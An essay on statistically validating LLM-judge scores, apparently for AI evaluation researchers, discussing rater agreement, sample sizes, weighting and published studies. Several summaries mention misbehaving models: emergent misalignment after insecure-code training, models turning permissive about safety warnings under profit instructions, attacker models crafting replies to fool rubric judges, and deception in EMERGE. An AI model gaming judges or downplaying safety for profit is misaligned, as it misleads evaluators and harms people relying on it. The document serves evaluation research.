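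Spearman's correction assumes that the readers' errors are unrelated to the truth, to one another and to the score's errors. Suppose the readers and the judge all dislike an informal tone, and this dislike accounts for half of the variance in the readers' errors and half of the judge's bias. The score's correlation with a reader then rises to 0.72, and the readers' correlation with one another rises to 0.83. The correction estimates the score's correlation with the truth at 0.79, although it is still 0.71.

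The reliability estimate must also come from similar raters and similar replies, since a more varied set of replies produces a higher estimate. Small samples make the estimate imprecise. With 50 replies, an estimated reliability of 0.67 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.8, which puts the corrected correlation between 0.65 and 0.82 even if the uncorrected correlation of 0.58 is exact. Corrected correlations can exceed 1, so researchers should always report the uncorrected correlation too.

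### Human agreement is not a ceiling

A judge can correlate with a human reader more strongly than two human readers correlate with each other, although researchers sometimes treat the agreement between two people as the upper limit. In the shared-error model, two readers correlate at 0.67. A perfect judge would correlate with either of them at √0.67, or 0.82, because only the reader's scores would contain errors.

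Averaging a panel's ratings raises the limit further. The average of five such readers has a reliability of 5 × 0.67/(1 + 4 × 0.67), or 0.91, so a perfect judge would correlate with it at 0.95. The score that correlates with the truth at 0.71 would correlate with the five-reader average at 0.67, the same as one reader with another, and a paper could misleadingly report this as human-level agreement. The fair comparison is with a sixth reader, who would correlate with the same average at 0.78.

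### Human raters in a study of profit mandates

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) used agreement between people as a benchmark for a panel of model judges. Eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer and reviewed a document with an ambiguous warning, such as safety incidents that rose from one to two to four over three quarters. Some of the models' instructions named maximising profitability as the primary objective. Three model judges labelled each response conservative, neutral or permissive, and the majority label counted. In an experiment of 3,600 trials, the main version of the profit instruction raised the share of permissive responses by 6.8 percentage points.

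Two people then labelled 100 of the responses, balanced across instructions and documents and drawn from all eight models.

| Pair | Same label | Kappa, three labels | Weighted kappa | Kappa, permissive or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 76% | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Judges and first person | 76% | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Judges and second person | 90% | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

So concludes that the judges agreed with each person at least as well as the two people agreed with each other. This holds for the last column, which matches the main result, but not quite for the three-label comparison with the first person. Neither gap is strong evidence, because a kappa of 0.68 from 100 cases has a standard error of about 0.07 if about half the responses were permissive, and So gives no intervals. The two people also differed noticeably in how closely they agreed with the judges. One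 of them had expertise in safety and compliance, but the paper doesn't identify which.

These figures support using the panel in place of a single human rater for this task. They are weaker evidence for the 6.8-point effect, because measuring that effect accurately requires the judges to make similar errors with and without the profit instruction. Their errors might differ if, for example, they treat any mention of profit as a sign of permissiveness. The audit had about 33 responses for each of the three versions of the instructions. If judges and people disagree on about 15% of responses, the difference in disagreement between two versions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the effect.

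Two other results address this concern more directly. When So rescored all 3,600 responses with the models' reasoning hidden, the effect was 6.7 points. The models also stated in a yes/no field whether the matter should go to the board, so no judge had to interpret their answers. The share recommending this fell from 74.4% to 60.5% under the same profit instruction.

### A second model as the second rater

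Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used a model as the second rater. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts giving harmful responses on unrelated subjects. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned.

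To check these ratings, GPT-4.1-mini rated 100 completions using the same prompt. Alpha was 0.63, just under the conventional minimum of 0.667, and the rank correlation was 0.60. With the ratings grouped into three levels, weighted kappa was 0.65. The sample had roughly equal numbers of low, middle and high scores, which ensured enough bad completions to compare, but the wide spread also makes agreement easier.

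Schreiber and Goldstein argue that Claude's consistency partly makes up for the low alpha. Claude gave 94% of the completions the same score in all three runs, and the intraclass correlation was 0.98. This check is useful because Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that model judges can contradict themselves between runs. But Claude's consistency also makes its disagreement with GPT-4.1-mini harder to dismiss as noise. If GPT-4.1-mini is equally consistent, Spearman's correction raises the judges' Pearson correlation only from 0.66 to 0.67, so almost all of their disagreement must be systematic. Part of the disagreement arises because GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the completions, compared with 39% for Claude.

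The paper also compares the two judges' average ratings for models trained on insecure and secure code. Claude gave the insecure group an average of 4.87 and the secure group 3.84, while GPT-4.1-mini gave them 3.50 and 2.96. Higher ratings mean better alignment, so both judges' averages run opposite to the paper's main finding. Schreiber and Goldstein explain that the sample mixes models with and without emergent misalignment, and that they did not expect it to show the effect. For the same reason, the judges' agreement on the direction is not evidence that the finding would hold with a different judge. The paper leaves a model-by-model comparison with other judges to future work.

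This design can show that models from two companies detect many of the same differences, but not that people would call the completions misaligned, because the two models may share errors. The largest effects would probably still appear with a different judge. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse after insecure training than after secure training in its two runs. The claim that only two of 12 open models show the effect consistently is less certain, because it depends on which smaller differences count as statistically significant. Qwen3-30B-Base, for example, had differences of 0.3 and 1.0 points, and only the second was significant.

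### Raters who agree and are wrong

Agreement between raters doesn't rule out errors as reliably as disagreement reveals them. If two raters score 100 transcripts that each have one right answer, and they disagree on six, they have made at least six errors between them. They may have made more, because both could be wrong about any of the 94 on which they agree.

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as the item on dropped correct answers shows. Suppose 20 of 100 replies change their answer after the user objects, but the original answer was correct in only ten of them. Two raters who don't know the subject assume the original answer was always correct and mark all 20. They agree on every transcript, so kappa is 1, but half of their positive ratings are wrong. Adding more raters who make the same assumption would leave kappa at 1.

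In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics that produce high agreement are also hard to exploit. They compared rubrics from six methods, most of which derive reusable items from people's choices between replies. Three model judges rated ordinary replies on each item, and alpha measured their agreement. An attacker model then wrote 500 replies per item, meant to score highly while violating the item's purpose. The *Verified Fool Rate* is the share of these replies that a judge rated at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirmed as exploits.

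The paper's example is a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days. Several judges could make the same mistake if none of them checked the policy.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, rubrics from Inverse CAI and AgentEval had almost the same agreement (alpha 0.805 and 0.811) but different fool rates (68.7% and 29.5%). Averaged over four datasets, Auto-Rubric had both the lowest agreement (alpha 0.32) and the lowest fool rate (29.7%) of the six methods.

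Roy and colleagues then rewrote the items from their own method to close the loopholes, for example by stating what a judge should not reward. The average fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but alpha also fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519, so someone who monitored only agreement would have missed the improvement.

Models filled every role in these tests, so the exact rates are uncertain. When three people checked the confirmed exploits, their majority agreed with the verifying model on 72.7% of them. Verification errors could explain the gap on HH-RLHF only if they were very uneven between the two rubrics. Even if every AgentEval exploit was real, the gap would disappear only if at most 43% of the Inverse CAI exploits were real. The small size of the rubrics, which had only three and four items, limits that comparison more seriously. The rewriting experiment covered about 20 items on each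 of four datasets, and is better evidence that exploitability can change without agreement changing.

### Items with more than one reasonable answer

Some items have no single right answer, so a disagreement between raters doesn't always mean that at least one of them made an error. A reply may leave out an objection that one reader considers important and another considers trivial, and the rubric may not specify whose standard applies. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues study cases in which a rater could reasonably give more than one rating in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025).

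The usual yes/no question makes raters choose one answer even when they find both reasonable, so the recorded answers don't show how many would accept each label. Suppose 100 people judge whether a reply is flattering. Forty accept only yes, 40 accept only no, and 20 find both answers reasonable. If those 20 all choose no, only 40% of the recorded answers are yes, although 60% of the raters would accept that label. Under a rule that calls a reply flattering when at least half of people would accept the label, the reply is flattering by the 60% figure but not by the 40% figure.

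Suppose a model judge rates the same answers as reasonable, in the same proportions, as people do, but chooses yes in undecided cases where people choose no. It will seem to disagree with them, although the only difference is how it breaks ties. A worse judge that also chooses no in those cases could get a higher agreement figure.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three sources of variation: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and how raters choose when they must give one answer. It proves that forced answers alone cannot recover what raters considered reasonable, even if nobody's attention lapses. In the paper's example, 40% yes answers could come from 40 people who were sure of yes and 60 who were sure of no, but other mixes of views could produce the same result.

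The remedy is to let raters select every answer they find reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option with instructions to use it whenever both yes and no are defensible. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that one rating per text with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced yes-or-no ratings. For 30% of texts, however, a single rating led to a different decision from the one the whole population of raters would make. The simulation deliberately included many indeterminate cases, so this percentage would be lower for clearer items.

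Human raters' random slips of attention usually affected the choice of judge less than tie-breaking did. These slips lower every judge's measured agreement, so they often leave the judges' ranking unchanged. Tie-breaking habits differ between judges and can reverse the ranking.

The same version includes a test with real comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so Guerdan and colleagues varied their assumption about how many people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Mistral Small's decisions matched people's on 6% of comments and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on 61%. If 40% would have, Mistral Small's matched on 100% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on 42%. The models' ratings were the same in both cases, and the recorded human answers could not show which assumption was right. The published version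 covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. In it, judges chosen using forced answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using all the answers raters found reasonable.

Rewriting an item can resolve an ambiguity, for instance by defining which objections count as relevant, but it can't settle a difference in values. Asking raters to look again and give their reasons helps distinguish both problems from careless mistakes. A rater who missed a sentence will usually change the rating, while two raters who disagree about whether tact excuses an omission will probably keep theirs.

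Spearman's correction treats such lasting differences as random error. Suppose half of the readers add 4 points to a sycophancy rating for a missing objection, and the other half add none because they consider the omission polite. Readers then add 2 points on average. The corrected correlation would estimate how well a score tracks that average, but even a score that matched the average perfectly would be 2 points off for every reader whenever an objection was missing.

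## Designing an independent check

A researcher could test the sycophancy score, which has coefficients of 3, 2 and 1, by asking people who have never seen its items to judge new transcripts. If their judgments match the score poorly, the model judge may have misread the replies, the coefficients may be wrong, or the items may leave something out. One study can separate these explanations, but only if the researcher plans for this before collecting any ratings.

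### Freezing the score and drawing the transcripts

The first step is to preregister the score and the result that would count as failure. The plan might require the hand-set score to correlate with readers' judgments more strongly than the equal-weights score does, by a margin chosen in advance. A positive correlation alone is too easy a target, because almost any count of faults would produce one.

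The transcripts should come from held-out prompts, and preferably from new models too. A researcher could collect 50 replies from each of eight models. Giving every model the same 50 prompts makes comparisons between models fairer, but using 400 different prompts gives more independent evidence about individual replies.

The researcher can draw similar numbers of replies from each level of the score. A simple random sample would waste much of the readers' time. With the frequencies used earlier for dropped answers (C), missing objections (O) and empty praise (P), about a third of replies have none of these faults and only one in fifty has C.

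Sampling in this way inflates the correlation because it spreads the scores more widely. Suppose the score correlates with readers' judgments at 0.50 in ordinary replies. If the sample increases the standard deviation of the scores by 50% and the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation rises to 0.65. The researcher needs to weight the sampled replies back to their normal frequencies before claiming the score works on ordinary replies.

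### Two groups of raters

The first group of readers judges each whole reply. They get a plain description of sycophancy and a scale from 0 to 10, but no items, model names or scores. At least two readers should rate each reply, so the researcher can estimate how reliable their judgments are. A second group rates only the items. No one can be in both groups, because learning the items would shape how they judge a whole reply.

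The researcher can then compute the score twice, once from the judge's item ratings and once from the second group's, and compare both versions with the first group's judgments. A third version uses the second group's ratings with fitted coefficients and is tested by cross-validation. The invented correlations below show how the results would differ depending on the main problem.

| Main problem | Judge's ratings, hand-set coefficients | People's ratings, hand-set coefficients | People's ratings, fitted coefficients |
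|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate item ratings | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Poor coefficients | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Missing items | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

A study that compared only the finished score with readers' judgments would report 0.55 in all three cases. The pattern in the last row could also arise because readers disagree with one another, which is why their reliability matters, or because no weighted sum can describe the behaviour.

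The comparison with physicians in *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) corresponds only to the second group. The paper compared the verdicts of its model judge, GPT-4.1, with those of physicians on whether replies met particular items. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.71, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. This is good evidence that the judge can stand in for a physician on those items, but it does not test the points assigned to them.

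### Simpler alternatives to the score

A correlation of 0.70 with readers' judgments sounds respectable until a simpler method reaches 0.72. The study should include three such methods.

Comparing the hand-set score with an equal-weights score shows whether the coefficients add anything. The researcher should test two equal-weights versions, one that counts faults and one that standardises the items first. The standardised version gives C far more weight.

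Comparing the full score with the best single item shows whether the other items add anything. If C alone predicts the readers' judgments as well as the full score does, the researcher could stop rating O and P. The researcher must pick this item from earlier data, not from the test transcripts.

The third alternative is to ask the same model judge for one overall rating from 0 to 10. If this rating matches the readers' judgments better than the weighted sum does, the rubric is reducing accuracy. The rubric may still be worth keeping, because it is easier for a developer to act on a finding that a model drops correct answers than on a rating of 6. Scoring separate items can also be more accurate, as in LLM-RUBRIC, where a network that combined GPT-3.5's answers to nine questions did better than GPT-3.5's own overall rating.

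### How many transcripts

Correlations from small samples are imprecise. The usual interval comes from a transformation that Ronald Fisher introduced:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The standard error of Fisher's z is about 1/√(n − 3). For a correlation of 0.70 on 50 transcripts, z is 0.867 and its standard error is 0.146. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from 0.581 to 1.153, which corresponds to correlations from 0.52 to 0.82. Most reasonable weightings of the same items would give correlations inside that range.

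Comparing two weightings on the same transcripts is more precise, because an odd reply or a careless reader affects both correlations similarly. The last column below gives the margin of error for the difference between two scores' correlations with the readers' judgments, when each correlation is 0.70 and the scores correlate with each other at 0.94, as the hand-set and equal-weights scores do. The calculation assumes roughly normal data, so it is only a guide for a score with seven possible values.

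| Transcripts | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.70 | Margin for the difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 | ±0.07 |
| 200 | 0.62 to 0.76 | ±0.03 |
| 400 | 0.65 to 0.75 | ±0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 | ±0.015 |

The researcher would need about 190 transcripts for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05, and about 1,200 for a difference of 0.02. If collecting that many isn't feasible, the researcher should state in advance that the study will be too small to distinguish between close weightings.

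Many published checks are smaller than this. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's open-source tool for measuring a chosen behaviour. The tool generates test scenarios, runs them on a model, and has a judge rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour appears. After finishing the judge's instructions, the team labelled 40 transcripts by hand and then ran 11 models as judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 0.75 to 0.92 and 0.57 to 0.86.

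Labelling the transcripts before running the judges kept the judges' scores from influencing the labels. But the labels came from the tool's developers, who had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of those two Claude models. Gupta and colleagues say this probably helped the two models rank highest. The 40 transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four transcripts for each. A correlation pooled across behaviours can be high because some behaviours are obvious in all their transcripts and others in none, so 0.86 doesn't show that the judge can rank replies within one behaviour.

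*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), checked its model judge separately on each behaviour it validated. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a learned direction to its internal activations. The study used the judge's ratings of 67 behaviours to measure how steering one affects the others. For 15 of the most important behaviours, one author rated 20 test items each without seeing the judge's scores. The team had already set the passing mark at a rank correlation of 0.70. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and the judge passed for four of the 15 behaviours.

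With 20 items, a measured correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.87, so a pass or fail on a single behaviour is weak evidence. But if the true correlation were 0.70 for every behaviour, about half of the 15 should have passed. The human ratings were also not fully independent, because the author made them by correcting a language model's drafts.

Ong and colleagues describe their judge as "rank-valid" but "not scale-calibrated". Such a judge can show which of two replies is more empathetic, but a rise from 1 to 2 on its scale may not be as large as a rise from 3 to 4. This matters for any score that researchers average, including theirs, because an average depends on the distances between ratings as well as their order. Even the claim about ranks has direct human support for only four of the 15 behaviours. For the other 11, it depends mainly on agreement with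 a second model judge.

### Oversampling rare cases

Suppose the researcher has 10,000 unseen replies, of which 200 drop a correct answer. The judge flags 680 replies, including 190 of those 200, and misses the other 10. A random sample of 400 replies would contain only about eight real cases. If the researcher instead samples 200 flagged and 200 unflagged replies, readers should find about 56.

The rate in that sample is 14%, seven times the true rate. To correct it, the researcher weights each reply by the number of replies it represents. A flagged reply stands for 680/200, or 3.4 replies, and an unflagged one for 9,320/200, or 46.6. The 56 cases, all from flagged replies, then stand for about 190 of the 10,000 replies. A single case among the unflagged replies would add 46.6 cases and raise the estimated rate from 1.9% to 2.4%, so the estimate of how many cases the judge misses depends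 on very few replies.

Unequal weights also reduce precision for questions about all replies. The *effective sample size*, which is the number of equally weighted ratings that would be about as precise, is

(Σw)² / Σw²

Here the 400 ratings are worth about 229.

The loss can be much greater. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. To choose its judges, one person labelled 425 responses without seeing the judges' scores. The sample overrepresented difficult cases, such as refusals and responses on which two earlier judges had disagreed. It included 31 of 1,924 explicit refusals but only 80 of 73,790 responses that both earlier judges had rated as clearly aligned.

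On about 185 of these labels, the kappa between Llama-3.1-70B and the human was 0.74 without weights and 0.59 with them. Weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 35. Domingues and colleagues chose their judges by the unweighted kappa, partly because the weighted intervals were too wide to separate the candidates. This choice is reasonable for finding the judge that handles hard cases best. The weighted kappa is closer to the judge's agreement with the human on typical responses, but it leaves out about a quarter of the collection, which could not have been sampled.

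The remaining labels, about 22 per behaviour, served as a test set. Averaged over the eight behaviours, kappa was 0.59 for Llama and 0.60 for the other chosen judge, GPT-4.1-mini. For deception, it was only 0.44 for Llama and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Deception was the behaviour that increased most in nine of the benchmark's 13 training datasets, so the human check is weak for one of the benchmark's main results.

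### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Researchers often have to decide whether an LLM judge agrees with people well enough to replace them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a statistical test for this. It requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three people and a judge have labelled the same replies. The test first sets aside Rater 1 and checks, for each reply, whether the judge or Rater 1 agrees more closely with the other two people. A tie counts for both. If the judge does at least as well as Rater 1 on 84% of replies, and Rater 1 does at least as well as the judge on 86%, their advantage probabilities are 0.84 and 0.86.

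The researcher also chooses an allowance, ε, to account for the judge's lower cost. The judge beats Rater 1 if its probability is significantly higher than Rater 1's probability minus ε. With an ε of 0.1, the judge in this example needs a probability significantly above 0.76. The researcher repeats this test for each rater and corrects for multiple comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, though the allowance means it can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

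On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting technique. With six models and four techniques, each dataset offered many chances to pass, so this result doesn't mean that a judge chosen in advance would usually pass.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a set of items and a few human labels for each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the alpha with the judge's labels included must be reliably above 0.56.

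Of 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset, 71 passed the test with the default prompt. With each judge's best of five prompting techniques, 95 passed, although picking the best result favours lucky ones. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little common judgment to preserve.

In the study of the sycophancy score, these tests fit the second group of raters best. They could show that the judge can replace a person in rating C, O and P, but not whether C should have three times the weight of P. A judge that shares the raters' mistakes could also pass them easily.

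### Correcting the judge's average

When the judge is cheap but biased, a small human sample can correct its average. Suppose the judge rates 10,000 replies and gives them a mean of 2.40. People rate a random 200 of the same replies on the same scale, and their ratings are 0.30 points lower than the judge's on average. The corrected mean is

2.40 + (−0.30) = 2.10

The uncertainty comes mostly from the human sample. If the human-minus-judge differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, their mean has a standard error of 1.0/√200, or 0.071. If the judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of their mean over 10,000 replies is only 0.015. The combined standard error is about √(0.071² + 0.015²), or 0.072, which gives a 95% interval of 1.96 to 2.24.

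Using the 200 human ratings alone would be less precise. If those ratings also have a standard deviation of 1.5, their mean has a standard error of 0.106, and matching the corrected estimate would take about 430 human ratings. The method saves effort only if the differences between the judge's ratings and the human ratings vary less than the human ratings themselves. With a very poor judge they would vary more, and the researcher would do better to use the human ratings alone.

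Statisticians call a general version of this method *prediction-powered inference*. Calderon and colleagues point out that it has a different purpose from the alternative annotator test, because it keeps people involved and corrects for the judge's errors. A judge that failed that test could still be useful here.

Each model needs its own correction. Suppose the judge's mean score is 2.40 for model A and 2.20 for model B, and human ratings average 0.30 lower than the judge's for A and the same as the judge's for B. The corrected means are 2.10 and 2.20, which reverses the order. But with 200 human ratings per model, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the data don't show which model is more sycophantic. Applying the same correction to both models would have kept the original order and hidden that it was in doubt.

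### Models built to show the behaviour

Researchers can also validate a score without ratings, using a *known-groups* check. They build one model to show the behaviour and another to lack it, then see whether the score separates them.

Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models ten quirks through hidden instructions and compared each with the same model without instructions. Bloom's judge, which could not see the instructions, separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion. When the developers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. The score may well have been right, but a check is hard to fail if developers can explain failures afterwards. It would be better for independent readers to confirm that the two groups differ before anyone computes a score.

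The model that conducts the conversations also affects the result. One quirk made the tested model increasingly peppy. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the average scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by only about one point, compared with about six points when other models ran them. A score can therefore fail because the scenarios never bring out the behaviour, even if the judge rates every transcript correctly.

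Domingues and colleagues used a more closely matched comparison. For 12 of their 13 harmful training datasets, they trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers. Four of their eight behaviours can increase simply because a model has lost ability. Across these four, the harmful training raised the benchmark's measure of misalignment by 0.26 on average, while the matched training lowered it by 0.02. The two kinds of training had similar effects on ability, so lost ability is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

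Known groups usually differ so much that almost any coefficients would separate them. A test of the coefficients needs groups that trade one fault against another. For example, one model could drop correct answers but otherwise behave well, while another omits objections and adds empty praise. The sycophancy score rates these two models as equally bad. If independent readers consistently judged one of them worse, that would be direct evidence against the equal rating.

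### Other measures and later conduct

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended checking convergent and discriminant validity by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods, since measures can agree simply because they share a method.

Suppose a researcher measures sycophancy and instability each in two ways, with a model judge and with a program that compares answers to a key. The two measures of sycophancy correlate at 0.50, but the judge's ratings of sycophancy and instability correlate at 0.70. Campbell and Fiske would count this against the judge's sycophancy score, because it agrees more with the same judge's rating of a different trait than with another measure of sycophancy.

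EMERGE's equally weighted average over eight behaviours correlated at 0.84 with the older measure of emergent misalignment, which uses eight general questions. Both used the same two judges and the same threshold, so errors in the judges' standards could have raised the correlation. Despite this correlation, the older measure explained only 28% of the variance in deception. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom ranked four Claude models for self-preference in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation, although the absolute values differed. They had modelled the example transcripts on that evaluation, so the two methods were not fully independent.

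A harder test is whether the scores predict later behaviour. The researcher could record each model's score before release, then some months later have reviewers who don't know the scores read a random sample of real conversations. If models with higher scores give in to mistaken users more often, the score predicts behaviour outside its own test. This evidence is still weak if there are few models, however many conversations the reviewers read. With ten models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.92.

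### Varying the coefficients

Even a good validation study will leave a range of defensible coefficients, so the researcher should show which conclusions hold across that range. People who build composite indices, such as rankings of countries or universities, face the same problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) recommends varying the weights and other choices, then reporting how the rankings change.

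Of the two models compared earlier, one drops correct answers 4 percentage points more often, and the other gives empty praise 10 points more often. The first model has the higher sycophancy score only if C's coefficient is more than 2.5 times P's. The researcher's ratio of 3 is just above that threshold. If ratios from 2 to 5 all seem reasonable, the order of the models depends on how much worse one considers a dropped answer than empty praise.

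*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compares three OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult conversations. A model judge rated six aspects of each reply from 1 to 10, and the total score uses hand-set weights. Crisis detection counts for 30% because the developers consider a missed crisis the most serious error. The study collected no human ratings to test the scores.

| Aspect | Weight | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
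|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 15% | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Reliability | 15% | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Consistency | 10% | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| Crisis detection | 30% | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 20% | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Boundary safety | 10% | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |
| Total, published weights | | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |
| Total, equal weights | | 9.23 | 9.23 | 9.26 |
| Total, 20 points moved from crisis detection to advice safety | | 9.33 | 9.23 | 9.21 |

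Moving just over 10 percentage points of weight from crisis detection to advice safety puts GPT-4o first, and moving 20 reverses the whole order. The published order stays the same under any combination of changes that alters each weight by up to 25% of its value, for example from 20% to 25%. Changes of up to 50% can put GPT-4o first. Readers who roughly share the developers' priorities will therefore get the same ranking, but those who consider unsafe advice the greater danger may not.

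With more models or items, a program can draw thousands of sets of coefficients from the plausible range and record how often each model comes first. It should also resample the transcripts each time, so that the results include sampling error. The percentage depends on the range the researcher chose, so a model that comes first in 80% of draws does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being the best.

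Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, recommend also measuring each component's effective weight, which can differ from its assigned weight. In the conversations with GPT-4o, scores varied far more on crisis detection than on any other aspect. Ignoring correlations between the six aspects, crisis detection accounts for about 85% of the variance in GPT-4o's total score, despite its assigned weight of 30%. For GPT-5-mini, whose crisis detection scores varied less, the share is about 44%.

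The three total scores did not differ significantly even with the published weights (p = 0.58), but crisis detection and advice safety changed significantly in opposite directions. A reader choosing between these models would learn more from those two results than from any weighted total.
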